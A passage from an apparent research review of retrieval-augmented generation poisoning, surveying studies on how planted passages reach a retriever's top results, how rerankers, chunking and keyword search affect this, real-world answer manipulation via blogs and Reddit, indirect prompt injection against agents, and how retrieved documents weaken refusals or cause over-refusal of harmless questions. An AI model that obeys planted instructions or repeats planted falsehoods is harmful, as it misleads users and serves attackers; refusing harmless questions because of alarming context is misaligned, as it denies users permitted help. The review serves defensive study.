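How well training can protect a retriever may depend on what the attacker knows. An attacker who knows the exact question and copies it will probably succeed however the model is trained. The success of attacks on a single topic is harder to predict. A useful retriever places related questions fairly close together, which lets one passage get near several of them, but better training might place the genuine answers even nearer to those questions. Broad attacks seem the easiest to prevent through training, since even ideal vectors rarely succeeded against MiniLM, which was trained by ordinary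 methods.

One retriever that searches well and withstands strong attacks would be enough to show that embedding search can be made robust, but no number of failures would show that it can't, because a better training method might still exist. GTE might be such a retriever, but the attack that had 0% success rates against it was fairly weak.

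## What remains without access to the retriever and in a full pipeline

Most of the success rates so far come from attackers who had the retriever's weights and whose passages only needed to rank high in one embedding search. Outsiders often lack the weights, and a working system usually cuts documents into chunks and may add keyword search and a reranker. Passages optimised for one retriever lose most of their effect under these conditions. Fluent text that repeats a question and answers it falsely loses much less, and planting it requires no access to any model.

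### Moving passages to another retriever

In 2023, Zhong and colleagues found that passages optimised for one retriever almost never worked on another, with success rates below 0.5% even between similar models. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* repeated the test in 2026 on three datasets, optimising fifty passages for each of eight retrievers and trying them on the other seven. Success rates stayed below 1% for all 56 pairings on every dataset. Even Contriever, the easiest target for an attacker who has the model's weights, hardly ever returned passages made for other retrievers.

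Some of these failures are weak evidence about transfer, because a passage that fails on its own target will probably fail on other retrievers too. On MS MARCO, the passages for four of the eight retrievers succeeded on less than 1% of questions even against the model they were made for. Passages that worked on their own target, such as those for BGE-M3 and Linq on HotpotQA, are better evidence. Contriever's passages were at a particular disadvantage because they get much of their score from long vectors, and the other seven retrievers ignore vector length.

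The study did not test a stronger attack, in which the attacker trains a substitute model to imitate the target and optimises against the substitute. Good imitations of large retrievers are expensive to train, and testing with a poor one would make the target look safer than it is. The team calls such attacks an important open threat that could, in principle, come closer to the success of white-box attacks.

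Weak transfer also gives no protection to a system with a public retriever, because an attacker who guesses the right model has its weights. *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers* describes retrievers of the type it tested as widely deployed, and all eight in its comparison are open. Weak transfer gives more protection to systems with a closed or modified model. Zhong and colleagues included Contriever and a version trained further on MS MARCO among the pairs they tested, so further training alone may make passages written for the public version ineffective, at least when they target questions on every subject.

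### Access through a paid interface

An attacker may also be able to buy embeddings from the company that provides the model. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) assumed that the attacker knows the user's question in advance and can send texts to the system's embedding model and receive their vectors. The attacker cannot see the model's weights or the searched collection, and plants one text per question. Chang and colleagues call this black-box access, though others would call it grey-box.

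The planted text reached the first five results for nearly all questions on all eight embedding models tested, including commercial models from OpenAI, Voyage AI and Alibaba. That comparison used only FiQA, a dataset of finance questions. Another test ran the attack on 11 datasets with a single model, GTE-ModernBERT. The success rate was close to 100% on seven of them and typically above 80% on harder ones such as MS MARCO. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore gives little protection if the provider sells its embeddings and the attacker can predict the question.

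Without optimisation, the same text never reached the first five results on any dataset. It was a general instruction to the language model, unrelated to the questions, so this failure is weak evidence about on-topic planted text.

How closely the genuine passages matched the question affected the attack, but the number of documents in the collection made no visible difference. On MS MARCO, the fifth-best genuine passage had a similarity to the question of about 0.75 on average when the attack succeeded, and as much as 0.82 when it failed.

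Chang and colleagues also obtained much better transfer than the earlier studies, though it varied widely. Text optimised on the smallest Qwen3 retriever reached the first five results for only 10% of questions on OpenAI's model. Text optimised on OpenAI's model did so for an average of 74% of questions across the eight models, including OpenAI's own, and fell below 60% only on Contriever.

Whether the text targets one question or many probably explains much of the gap between 74% and less than 1%. Text made for one question can succeed by using words related to its subject, which any good retriever will recognise. A passage made for a large group of loosely related questions has less shared subject matter to use, so it has to exploit the peculiarities of one model. FiQA also has only about 58,000 documents, compared with millions in the collections used for the other transfer tests. Chang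 and colleagues still suspect that, to succeed, an attacker needs to know what type of embedding model the system uses, or guess it well.

### Chunks and rerankers

Nie and colleagues define the signal retention rate as the best chunk's similarity to the question divided by the whole document's. They measured it on 100 documents for each of three published attacks. With the smallest chunks, the median was 0.32 for PoisonedRAG, 0.30 for Joint-GCG and 0.34 for RAG Paradox. Every document scored below 0.70, the level at which the rerankers in the study reliably promoted a chunk.

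The smallest chunks, however, held 128 characters, or about 20 English words. Chunks of 512 characters, or about 85 words, are closer to DPR's 100-word blocks, and at that size the medians were around 0.7. The low figure for PoisonedRAG is also puzzling. Its planted documents contain the target question, so the chunk containing it should match at least as well as the whole document. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, also planted text that repeated the question and found no consistent difference between chunks of 512 and 768 tokens. Chunking probably weakens the attacks most when the chunks are very small or the planted documents are long.

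Nie and colleagues then measured how often the three attacks changed the answer across six language models and three datasets. With embedding search alone, the attacks produced the attacker's answer for 84% to 96% of the target questions. Adding chunking and reranking reduced this to between 12% and 37%. Under these conditions, Joint-GCG, which is optimised against both the retriever and the generator, had the highest success rate, at 27% to 37%.

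*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* tested reranking without changing the chunks. The team sampled 500 questions from Natural Questions and used Llama 3 8B to write the answers. The team had trained two rerankers on ordinary documents, with no examples of attacks. One is called MiniLM, like the retriever in earlier sections, but does a different job. The table shows how often Llama 3 gave the attacker's answer.

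| Planted text | No reranker | MiniLM reranker | ELECTRA reranker |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorruptRAG-AS | 85.8% | 3.0% | 7.0% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| Prompt injection | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 44.2% | 15.8% | 21.0% |
| Plain disinformation | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |

Plain disinformation was the weakest attack without a reranker, but adding one reduced its success the least. With the ELECTRA reranker, it did almost as well as the best of the other attacks. This is consistent with rerankers giving higher scores to coherent text that answers the question, since a well-written false article fits that description better than a set of instructions to the model.

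The white-box version of PoisonedRAG did worse than the black-box version in all three columns, although its attacker knows more. The white-box version's low figures therefore result from a poor attack as well as a helpful reranker.

The team describes appending the user's question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of planted text that already contains it. A reranker without this step might filter out less planted text than the table suggests. Both Nie and colleagues and *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* report that attacks designed for pipelines with a reranker recover much of their lost effectiveness.

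### Why BM25 resists one attack and not another

Zhong and colleagues optimised some passages against Contriever and others against BM25, but neither set fooled BM25 on any question. But BM25 was the most vulnerable of the three retrievers that Pereira and colleagues tested. They planted fluent, encyclopedic paragraphs that repeated the question and asserted a wrong answer.

BM25 adds up a contribution from each word of the question that appears in the passage. For passages of average length and a common setting of the formula, this is

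contribution of a word = w × 2.2f / (f + 1.2)

where w is higher for rarer words and f is the number of times the word appears in the passage. One occurrence contributes w, and however often the word is repeated, it can never contribute more than 2.2w. Suppose the question is "What is the fee to register a company?", and the weights are 0.5 for "what", 4 for "fee", 4 for "register", 3 for "company" and zero for the rest. Three passages of average length would score as follows:

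| Passage | Score |
|---|---|
| "What" repeated fifty times | 1.1 |
| A genuine page with "register" and "company", but "cost" instead of "fee" | 7.0 |
| A false answer that repeats the question | 11.5 |

The first passage resembles those that Zhong and colleagues obtained when they optimised against BM25 for broad groups of questions. The questions in such groups mostly share common words, which add almost nothing to a BM25 score. The third passage matches only one question, but it contains all of that question's rare words.

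The difference also has a geometric explanation. BM25's score is a dot product of two very long vectors, each with one number per vocabulary word. Two questions that share no words therefore have vectors at right angles, even if they are about the same subject, so aiming a passage at the mean of many such questions works poorly.

Pereira and colleagues tested 432 configurations, covering every combination of two datasets, three retrievers, three numbers of retrieved passages, three arrangements of databases, two chunk sizes, two chunk overlaps and two generators. On average, planted text reached the prompt 4 percentage points less often with the dense retriever BGE than with BM25, and 17 points less often with a graph-based retriever, which follows links between related documents. The attack also changed the answer less often than with BM25, by 7 points with BGE and 14 points with the graph-based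 retriever.

BM25 was only slightly more exposed than BGE. The choice of generator affected the answers more, since OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 17 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout. These averages come from 100 pairs of similar questions, and the gaps between retrievers varied between the two datasets, so their ranking may not hold on other data.

It did not hold in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The researchers planted five texts per question, each repeating the question and adding unrelated material, and counted how often at least one reached the first ten results. SciFact contains scientific claims to check, and NFCorpus contains health and nutrition queries. Latent semantic analysis (LSA) is an older way of computing text vectors from the words that documents share.

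| Search method | SciFact | NFCorpus |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 100% | 87.6% |
| LSA | 100% | 82.4% |
| BM25 and LSA combined | 100% | 91.0% |
| BGE-small, a dense retriever | 100% | 98.8% |

On NFCorpus, the dense retriever was more vulnerable than BM25. Both collections have only a few thousand documents, but the results agree with those of Pereira and colleagues on the main point, that copying the question works against both keyword and embedding search. But when Chang and colleagues put a copy of the question in front of their unrelated instruction, the text reached the top five results for only about 20% of questions on ArguAna, a collection of debating arguments whose queries average 193 words.

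The attacker doesn't need the exact question either. On 162 longer SciFact queries, Sung and colleagues gave the attacker only two randomly chosen words from each query, about a fifth of its useful words. Planted texts still reached the top ten results of the combined search for 39.5% of these queries, and for 89.5% when the attacker had four words. An outsider may well guess a few of the words people use to ask about a subject.

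Hybrid search, which combines keyword and embedding results, is better at keeping nonsense passages out of a language model's prompt than at keeping out well-worded false text that repeats the question. Under reciprocal rank fusion, a text that ranks first in both lists gets the highest possible score, twice that of a nonsense passage that ranks first in the embedding results but is missing from the keyword results. *Semantic Chameleon* reports that a simple mix of BM25 and embedding search blocked all the gradient-guided attacks in its experiments. In tests by Sung and colleagues, combining BM25 with LSA gave no protection against text that repeated the question, and on NFCorpus the combination was slightly more exposed than either method alone.

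### More correct documents, fewer changed answers

Studies of poisoning usually use different questions and language models, which makes their success rates hard to compare. Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, ran 13 attacks under the same conditions, with Contriever as the retriever and GPT-4o-mini as the generator. They used five standard question-answering datasets and made two expanded versions of each by adding texts that give the correct answer. The table shows the success rates of five attacks on Natural Questions. JamInject is designed to make the model refuse to answer, and the other four are designed to make it give a chosen wrong answer.

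| Attack | Original collection | Medium expansion | Large expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, white-box | 97% | 14% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| JamInject | 85% | 3% | 2% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 64% | 15% | 5% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |

For most questions in the original collection, only one of the first five search results was a correct text, so planted texts had few correct ones to displace. The expansions filled more of these five places with correct texts, which any planted texts still retrieved had to outweigh to change the model's answer. CorruptRAG-AK withstood the expansions best because its design maximises the effect of each planted text. It still succeeded on 44% of MS MARCO questions after the large expansion.

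This is reassuring for questions that many reliable documents answer, but less so for obscure subjects, new products and invented events, where few or no correct texts exist. Standard datasets with a single correct text per question are closer to these cases than to popular subjects, so the high attack success rates on them are not simply unrealistic.

To reduce attack success much, the extra texts have to contain new evidence that can compete with the adversarial text. When Pereira and colleagues added a second, clean copy of the same documents, attack success fell by only about 4 points.

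Retrieving more passages isn't a reliable defense. On the original Natural Questions collection, Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks worked equally well however many texts the system retrieved, because the additional texts were mostly irrelevant. On the expanded collections, retrieving more texts added both planted and correct ones, and most attacks became no more effective. Pereira and colleagues found that retrieving five passages instead of two raised the chance of a planted text entering the prompt by 9 percentage points.

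The benchmark also covers six more complex RAG designs, including systems that search repeatedly or follow several lines of search at once. Texts made for a simple system still worked on many of them, since these designs also answer from retrieved text. FLARE, which searches only when the model seems to need it, was much harder to attack because it often read no retrieved text. Attacks also did worse in multi-turn conversations, because the system rewrote each question using the earlier dialogue and the planted text then matched the search less closely. Commercial assistants also reword searches, which should make attacks tied to an exact question less reliable. Systems that retrieve images along with text, and agents that look up solutions to earlier tasks, remained vulnerable.

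All ten language models in a separate comparison were substantially vulnerable on Natural Questions, but Anthropic's Claude was much more resistant than the others. The models date from early 2025 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about their current successors. It does show that developers can make a generator more resistant to the same retrieved text.

### Manipulation outside the laboratory

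Marketers now try to get their clients into AI answers, a practice called generative engine optimisation (GEO). Much of it is ordinary publicity, but the same methods can spread false claims. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* describes a growing industry that uses self-serving blog posts to skew chatbots' answers. It cites reports by the Wall Street Journal and the BBC, whose journalist Thomas Germain planted the hot-dog ranking. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) covers the abuse of GEO in finance and passes on advice to treat an AI summary of a company's accounts as a starting point for investigation.

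According to CloudTweaks' *Mapping the Attack Surface* (2026), an interview with a researcher at the security company Lasso Security, the company got a fabricated medical claim into AI answers by applying ordinary content-optimisation techniques to a normal-looking website. It used no hidden code or prompt injection. The success rate reached 98% in some cases, which is the best result rather than an average. *GEO Poisoning Can Manipulate AI-Generated Answers* (Underhill, 2026) covers the same research, so the two reports count as one piece of evidence.

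404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports that as few as 13 words on a site such as Reddit or Wikipedia can change what an AI agent recommends. The original study is *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, by Tingwei Zhang, Harold Triedman and Vitaly Shmatikov of Cornell Tech. According to Truelogic's *Google Extends Spam Enforcement to AI-Generated Answers; Cornell Research Reveals Detection Challenge* (2026), the planted words put a recommendation into 38% to 51% of the agents' sessions.

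According to Search Engine Land, the Cornell team ran the full attack only on STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, three open-source research agents. The team checked how often commercial agents from OpenAI and Google cited user-written pages, but did not try to manipulate those agents because that would have meant publishing altered content on the open web. The study's percentages therefore don't apply to ChatGPT or Google's AI search. After an early version of the study became public, however, several online communities reported that people had targeted them with content meant to manipulate AI answers, and they changed their moderation practices.

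The marketing agency Truelogic, citing the trade publication Search Engine Journal, reports that Google's spam update of 24 June 2026 extended the company's rules to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in search. The change suggests that Google considers such manipulation a problem outside the laboratory, though it doesn't show how common the practice is.

Attackers can also reach private collections. Chang and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a security flaw catalogued in 2025, in which an attacker could get text into the collection just by sending an email. Through indirect prompt injection, the poisoned email could then extract sensitive data without any action by the user.

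The websites, blog posts and forum comments in these accounts used ordinary persuasive wording. None of the accounts describes text optimised token by token against an embedding model. An outsider has good reasons to prefer ordinary wording, because it reads naturally to moderators, suits a reranker, contains the words that a keyword search matches, and works without knowledge of which retriever the system uses.

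Attacks that use optimised text may still go unreported. Journalists and researchers can find a readable blog post and trace an answer back to it, but few outsiders can inspect the passages retrieved from a company's files. ANSSI also warns that some published attacks are already in use. The lack of a documented case is therefore only moderate evidence that nobody has tried this attack.

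## How retrieved text changes what a model refuses

Once a passage is in the prompt, the model may repeat a false claim from it, obey an instruction hidden in it, or answer a harmful request it would otherwise have refused. Unlike the first two effects, the third can occur even when every retrieved document is accurate and harmless, so it also matters to operators whose collections nobody has poisoned.

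### A false claim repeated

*In RAG We Trust?* (Fasolino, 2026) measured the effect of false claims by altering passages after the search had selected them, so the search played no part in the outcome. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, received three passages per question and was told to answer only from them or reply that there was not enough information. Simple rules changed a name or a number or inserted "never". For example, one altered passage placed the Eiffel Tower in Madrid.

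In the table, "correct answers lost" counts only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unaltered passages.

| Passages altered | Correct answers lost | Answers containing a false value | Answers declining to commit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 31.3% |
| 1 | 35.7% | 10.8% | 34.8% |
| 2 | 54.0% | 23.5% | 46.0% |
| 3 | 72.0% | 15.2% | 62.9% |

With all three passages altered, the model lost 72% of its correct answers, but it mostly declined to answer and seldom repeated a false value. It repeated swapped names and numbers in about 15% of answers, but repeated inserted negations in only 1%. These edits were crude, and texts written to support a specific wrong answer, such as those in PoisonedRAG, succeed much more often.

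The study covers one small model and 37 distinct questions, so the 72% has a 95% confidence interval from about 52% to 92%. The rules could alter only passages that contained something to change, so the rows of the table cover different mixes of questions, which may account for part of the rise.

In a control experiment, the model answered 83.7% of the questions correctly without documents, but it declined all 147 times when it received three true but irrelevant passages. This matters for the safety tests because a model instructed to use only its documents may decline a harmful question just because the documents don't answer it.

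### An instruction obeyed

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), by the AI security company Gray Swan and co-authors, reports on a public competition in which 464 people hid instructions in material that AI agents read while using tools, writing code or operating a computer. Participants tried to make the agent do something harmful without showing any sign of it in its final reply. About 3% of the 272,000 attempts on 13 leading models succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

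A low success rate per attempt protects less well against an attacker who can keep trying. If attempts were independent, a 0.5% chance of success on each would give about a 39% chance (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰) of at least one success in 100 tries. The figures also describe older models. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the competition has run several more times, up to August 2026.

When retrieval weakens a refusal, the user openly asks for something harmful, and the retrieved text makes the model more willing to provide it.

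### Harmful questions with harmless documents

An and colleagues asked 11 models 5,592 harmful questions from nine existing datasets. Each model answered once without documents and once with the five Wikipedia paragraphs that a keyword search ranked highest. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. For Llama-3-8B, the share of unsafe answers rose from 0.3% without documents to 9.2% with them. Its unsafe answers covered seven of 16 risk categories without documents and all 16 with them.

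To see whether harmful documents explained the unsafe answers, An and colleagues had two language models check the retrieved text and reviewed a sample by hand. In 94.7% of cases, none of the five paragraphs contained a harmful answer to the question. The table shows how often seven of the models gave an unsafe answer.

| Model | No documents | Harmless documents | At least one harmful document |
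|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Gemma-7B | 3.4% | 2.2% | 15.9% |
| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
| Zephyr-7B | 38.5% | 36.7% | 76.9% |

Harmful documents were the more dangerous kind, but they were rare. For Llama-3-8B, the overall rate is made up as follows:

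0.947 × 7.9% + 0.053 × 31.5% = 7.5% + 1.7% = 9.2%

About four fifths of its unsafe answers therefore followed harmless documents. The last column of the table is harder to interpret than the middle one because most of the harmful documents were about malware. The questions in that column therefore differ from the rest, and some of the increase may come from the questions.

A single retrieved paragraph could change a model's behaviour considerably, and models tended to give unsafe answers more often as the number of paragraphs grew. They gave unsafe answers about as often when told to rely on the documents alone as when allowed to use their own knowledge.

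An and colleagues call Gemma-7B's safety deceptive, although harmless documents appear not to affect it. They gave all eleven models harmless questions along with paragraphs containing the answers. Gemma answered only 42.5% correctly and refused 22.2%, while every other model answered at least 63% correctly and refused less than 5%. Gemma often wrongly judged the documents irrelevant, and a model that uses documents poorly will also miss harmful material in them. But a model can use documents well and still be safe. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest accuracy, at 77.8%, and was also the safest model when given documents.

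### Agents that search for themselves

The models in that study received their documents automatically, whereas an agent can decide whether to search and what to search for. In *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) tested four small open models and GPT-4o-mini without retrieval, with Wikipedia and with web search. Averaged over the five models and two sets of harmful requests, the refusal rate fell from 90% without retrieval to 71% with Wikipedia, and to 69% or 72% with web search, depending on the software that ran the agent.

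On harmful requests, almost all of the drop in safety came with the first step, from no retrieval to Wikipedia, although the paper describes safety as getting steadily worse as access widens. The average safety score fell from 4.7 to 4.2 out of 5, a smaller drop than in refusals, so many of the requests that agents no longer refused must have received fairly acceptable answers.

Yu and colleagues then varied the retrieval for one model, Llama 3.2 3B. A single document from one search caused most of the drop in safety, and allowing ten documents in each of four rounds of searching reduced safety only slightly more. Switching to a search method that found 50% of the relevant documents in a separate test, up from 17%, did not make the agent less safe. On 250 harmless prompts, safety scores were about the same with and without web search.

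They conclude from this that the mere presence of retrieved text weakens refusals, regardless of how much text there is or how accurate it is. The evidence is incomplete because the experiments varied how much the agent retrieved and how well it searched, but not whether the text was relevant to the request. The effect might occur with any text, or only with text about the harmful topic.

*SafeSearch* (Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues, 2025) compared models that always receive documents with agents that can choose not to search. The table shows what share of the answers to 313 harmful instructions were harmful.

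| Model | No retrieval | Always retrieves | Chooses when to search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 31.3% | 70.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 14.3% | 51.0% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 8.8% | 17.3% | 7.9% |
| Mistral-NeMo-Minitron-8B | 1.9% | 11.4% | 11.2% |

All four models were less safe when they always received documents than when they had no retrieval. But the Qwen models were safer if they could choose whether to search, probably because an agent can refuse before it searches. With that choice, the largest Qwen model was about as safe as it was without retrieval. Training the 7B agent to answer factual questions more accurately raised its rate of harmful answers from 27.3% to 36.3%, even though none of the training questions were harmful. Removing unsafe documents from the trained agent's search results lowered the rate only to 35.2%.

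Harmful answers were most common when the agent had written an unsafe search query. This does not show that the search caused the harmful answer, because an agent that is already likely to comply is also more likely to search for harmful material.

### Five models under four conditions

For RAG-Safety-Bench, Indira Saravanan and Fraser chose the documents themselves instead of running a search. They used 346 harmful questions in 20 categories, all answerable from Wikipedia. They gave each question to five open models without documents, with a set containing the answer, with a set on the same topic but without the answer, and with random harmless documents.

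The table shows how often each model gave the correct answer to a harmful question. Claude Opus 4.7 compared each response with a reference answer and agreed with human annotators on at least 95% of a sample.

| Model | No documents | Answer included | Same topic, no answer | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 41.3% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 41.0% | 12.7% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.9% | 82.9% | 17.3% | 2.3% |
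| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 74.9% | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 90.7% | 18.8% | 0.9% |

When the documents contained the answer, the share of harmful questions answered correctly rose to between 41% and 91%. Under the same condition, all five models answered 82% to 92% of harmless questions correctly, so they were all able to use the documents. Llama and Phi answered correctly much less often when the question was harmful, which suggests that their safety training still had some effect.

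Documents that were on the same topic but didn't contain the answer lowered the rate of correct answers for three models and raised it slightly for two. Gemma's rate fell from 25.7% to 8.7%, so the documents made it less likely to give some answers it could produce without them.

Because a correct answer is not always harmful, Indira Saravanan and Fraser judged harm separately, counting a response as harmful if at least two of three safety classifiers flagged it. Fewer responses were judged harmful than were correct. The classifiers passed some correct answers that described historical events or non-violent crimes, though Indira Saravanan and Fraser think many of these should have counted as harmful. Other correct answers included a note that the information was for education only.

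Every model's responses were judged most harmful when the documents contained the answer and least harmful when the documents were random. With documents on the same topic, judged harm was at or below the no-document level for Gemma, Llama and Ministral, slightly above it for Phi, and clearly above it for Qwen. Qwen's accuracy barely changed, so it was apparently adding harmful material of its own that did not match the reference answer, which would not have been visible from accuracy alone.

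Qwen's results also show that testing a model without documents can mislead. Qwen was the third safest of the five models without documents, but the least safe with them, whether the documents held the answer or were only on the same topic. Phi was the safest both with and without documents, so the ranking without documents is still somewhat useful.

The rates depend on which classifier judges the responses. The three classifiers flagged 14%, 17% and 20% of all responses, and they often disagreed about which ones. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.66 for one pair and just under 0.5 for the other two. The broad pattern across the four conditions was similar for all three classifiers, so it is more reliable than any single percentage.

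### Information, topic, length or inability

The information that retrieved documents supply has the largest effect on what a model refuses. It cannot explain every unsafe answer, because most of those that An and colleagues recorded followed documents that contained no harmful answer. Another possible explanation is topic drift, in which text about a dangerous subject leads the model to bring up harmful knowledge from its training.

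Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, tested this with real web pages that ranged from warnings against a harmful act to material that enabled it. Eight open models received a harmful request together with a page to consult. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 for a safe refusal to 5 for full compliance. These are the averages over the eight models:

| Page in the prompt | Harm score |
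|---|---|
| None | 1.80 |
| Unrelated to the request | 1.72 |
| On the topic, arguing against the act | 2.25 |
| On the topic, enabling the act | 2.91 |

Even retrieved pages that discouraged a harmful act made the models' answers more harmful than they were with no page. Nawal and colleagues found that the harmful details in the answers were often not on the page, so they must have come from the model. When the team masked the topic-specific words but kept the page's disapproving tone, the models went back to refusing.

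This seems to conflict with RAG-Safety-Bench, in which documents on the same topic clearly raised judged harm for only one model in five. Splitting the eight models by family resolves much of the conflict. Discouraging pages raised the average score of the four Qwen2.5 models by 0.70, but that of the other four by only 0.20. Gemma-3-12B, which is in both studies, showed no increase in either. Topic drift therefore looks strong in Qwen models and weak or absent in several others. Training probably accounts for the difference, but nobody has yet identified what in Qwen's training causes it.

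Context length is a weaker explanation. Developers do most safety training on short prompts, so a long one might be unlike those the model saw in that training. But random documents also lengthen the prompt, and they made every model in RAG-Safety-Bench safer. The unrelated pages that Nawal and colleagues used had almost no effect. *When Refusals Fail* (2025) added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to agents' prompts and found that refusals rose in some models and fell in others. Very long prompts can therefore change refusals, but a few retrieved paragraphs are far shorter.

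The random documents were an imperfect control because many of the refusals they produced said that the documents did not contain the information. These refusals hide any effect of length, since they don't show whether the model would otherwise have been willing to answer. The unrelated web pages have the same problem because the harm score treats every refusal as safe.

Newer models may rely less on their documents in this way. In *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026), the search tool sometimes returned a refusal with an explanation instead of results. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen3 models then declined unanswerable questions much more often, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 answered from memory. These were ordinary factual questions, but the result suggests that a missing document won't reliably stop a strong model from answering, so safety would have to come from the model's own refusals.

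The way the task is set up also affects whether a model refuses. Yu and colleagues, like An and colleagues, suspect that the model treats the request as a summarising job. Nawal and colleagues tested a similar idea by changing only the order of events. The average harm score was 2.66 when the agent fetched the page in response to the harmful request, and 2.44 when it fetched the same page first, in response to a harmless instruction, and then saw the harmful request. Having already acted on a request seems to make a model somewhat less likely to refuse it. But 2.44 is well above the score of 1.80 without a page, so timing explains only a small part of the increase.

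These explanations are compatible. When a document contains the answer, that information is probably the main reason the model refuses less. The topic and the set-up of the task can weaken refusals even without the answer, though how much depends heavily on the model.

### Refusing harmless questions

Retrieved text can also make a model refuse harmless questions. In *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2025) combined harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, some or all of which could be harmful. The questions covered medicine, chemistry, law, finance, cybersecurity and a general category. Llama-3.1-8B refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Qwen1.5-7B refused 4.7%.

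The Llama model seldom refused when all the passages were harmless. Refusals rose steeply as the number of harmful passages increased, and questions about chemistry were the most affected, followed by medicine and law. Some refusals may reflect missing information, since the prompt restricted the model to its passages and a harmful passage may not answer a harmless question. Missing information is unlikely to explain all the refusals, because the Qwen model had the same passages and nearly always answered.

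Answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones may be linked failures. In RAG-Safety-Bench, Llama-3.1-8B was one of the two safest models and a later Qwen model was the least safe with relevant documents. A model that reacts strongly to dangerous text may refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, while a model that mostly ignores the danger may answer more of both. Two model families are too few to establish this, and the Qwen models were from different generations. But a developer who measures only harmful answers could mistake a model that refuses too much for a safe one.

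An attacker can use over-refusal to disrupt a service. Planting alarming text on a subject could stop an assistant from answering ordinary questions about it, without causing it to give false answers. The attacker would still have to get the text retrieved, and the effect would depend on the model.

### Commercial models

Commercial models have generally done better than small open ones, but the tests are getting old. An and colleagues tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024. Retrieval roughly tripled GPT-4o's rate of unsafe answers even when the documents were harmless, while Claude's rate stayed below 1%.

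Nawal and colleagues repeated their test of discouraging pages on six closed models. The average harm score rose for all six, but by less than 0.1 for GPT-4, o4-mini and Claude Sonnet. It rose by 0.22 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.39 for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 0.61 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without a page, Claude Sonnet averaged exactly 1.00, meaning it refused every request. Strong safety training therefore seems to reduce the effect considerably but not eliminate it.

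More recent evidence comes from systems that search the web repeatedly and then write a long report. *SciHazard* (2026) tested 31 models and systems on dangerous scientific requests. OpenAI's o3 had an average harm score of 0.597 on its own and 1.601 as o3 Deep Research. DeepSeek-R1 rejected 53.7% of requests on its own and 12.1% as part of an open research agent. Retrieval may not account for the whole difference, because a research system may also have different training and instructions, and a longer report has more room for harmful detail.

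The closest tests of newer models don't measure whether they refuse harmful requests. *HopRefusalBench* (2026) ran GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 with and without search to study whether they decline properly when a chain of reasoning breaks down. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left commercial models out of their tests because the harmful questions would have violated the providers' terms of service, and they encourage researchers with internal access to run the benchmark and publish the results. Until someone does, the results for small open models are weak evidence about the assistants that most people use.

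### What control over retrieval adds

A weakened refusal benefits the person who asks the harmful question. In most of these tests, that person did not control any of the documents in the collection, since an ordinary search already returned some on the topic. A stranger who plants a passage has more to gain from false claims, hidden instructions or unwanted refusals. Control over retrieval would help most if the person asking also chose the text, for example by pasting a link or uploading a file. That person would not need to get the text ranked highly in a search.

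A simple formula shows how much a harmful document could add. If a share *r* of harmful questions brings up at least one harmful document, then

P(unsafe answer) = r × P(unsafe, given a harmful document) + (1 − r) × P(unsafe, given harmless documents)

In the study by An and colleagues, *r* was 5.3%. If it rose to 50% and the other rates stayed the same, unsafe answers would rise from 9.2% to 19.7% for Llama-3-8B and from 1.0% to 3.8% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Even with *r* at 100%, they would reach only 31.5% and 6.8%. An attacker who controls the search completely can change *r* and the choice of documents, but how often a given document leads to an unsafe answer still depends on the model. These estimates are rough because the two kinds of document were paired with different questions, and a document chosen to fit the question might lead to unsafe answers more often than one found by chance.

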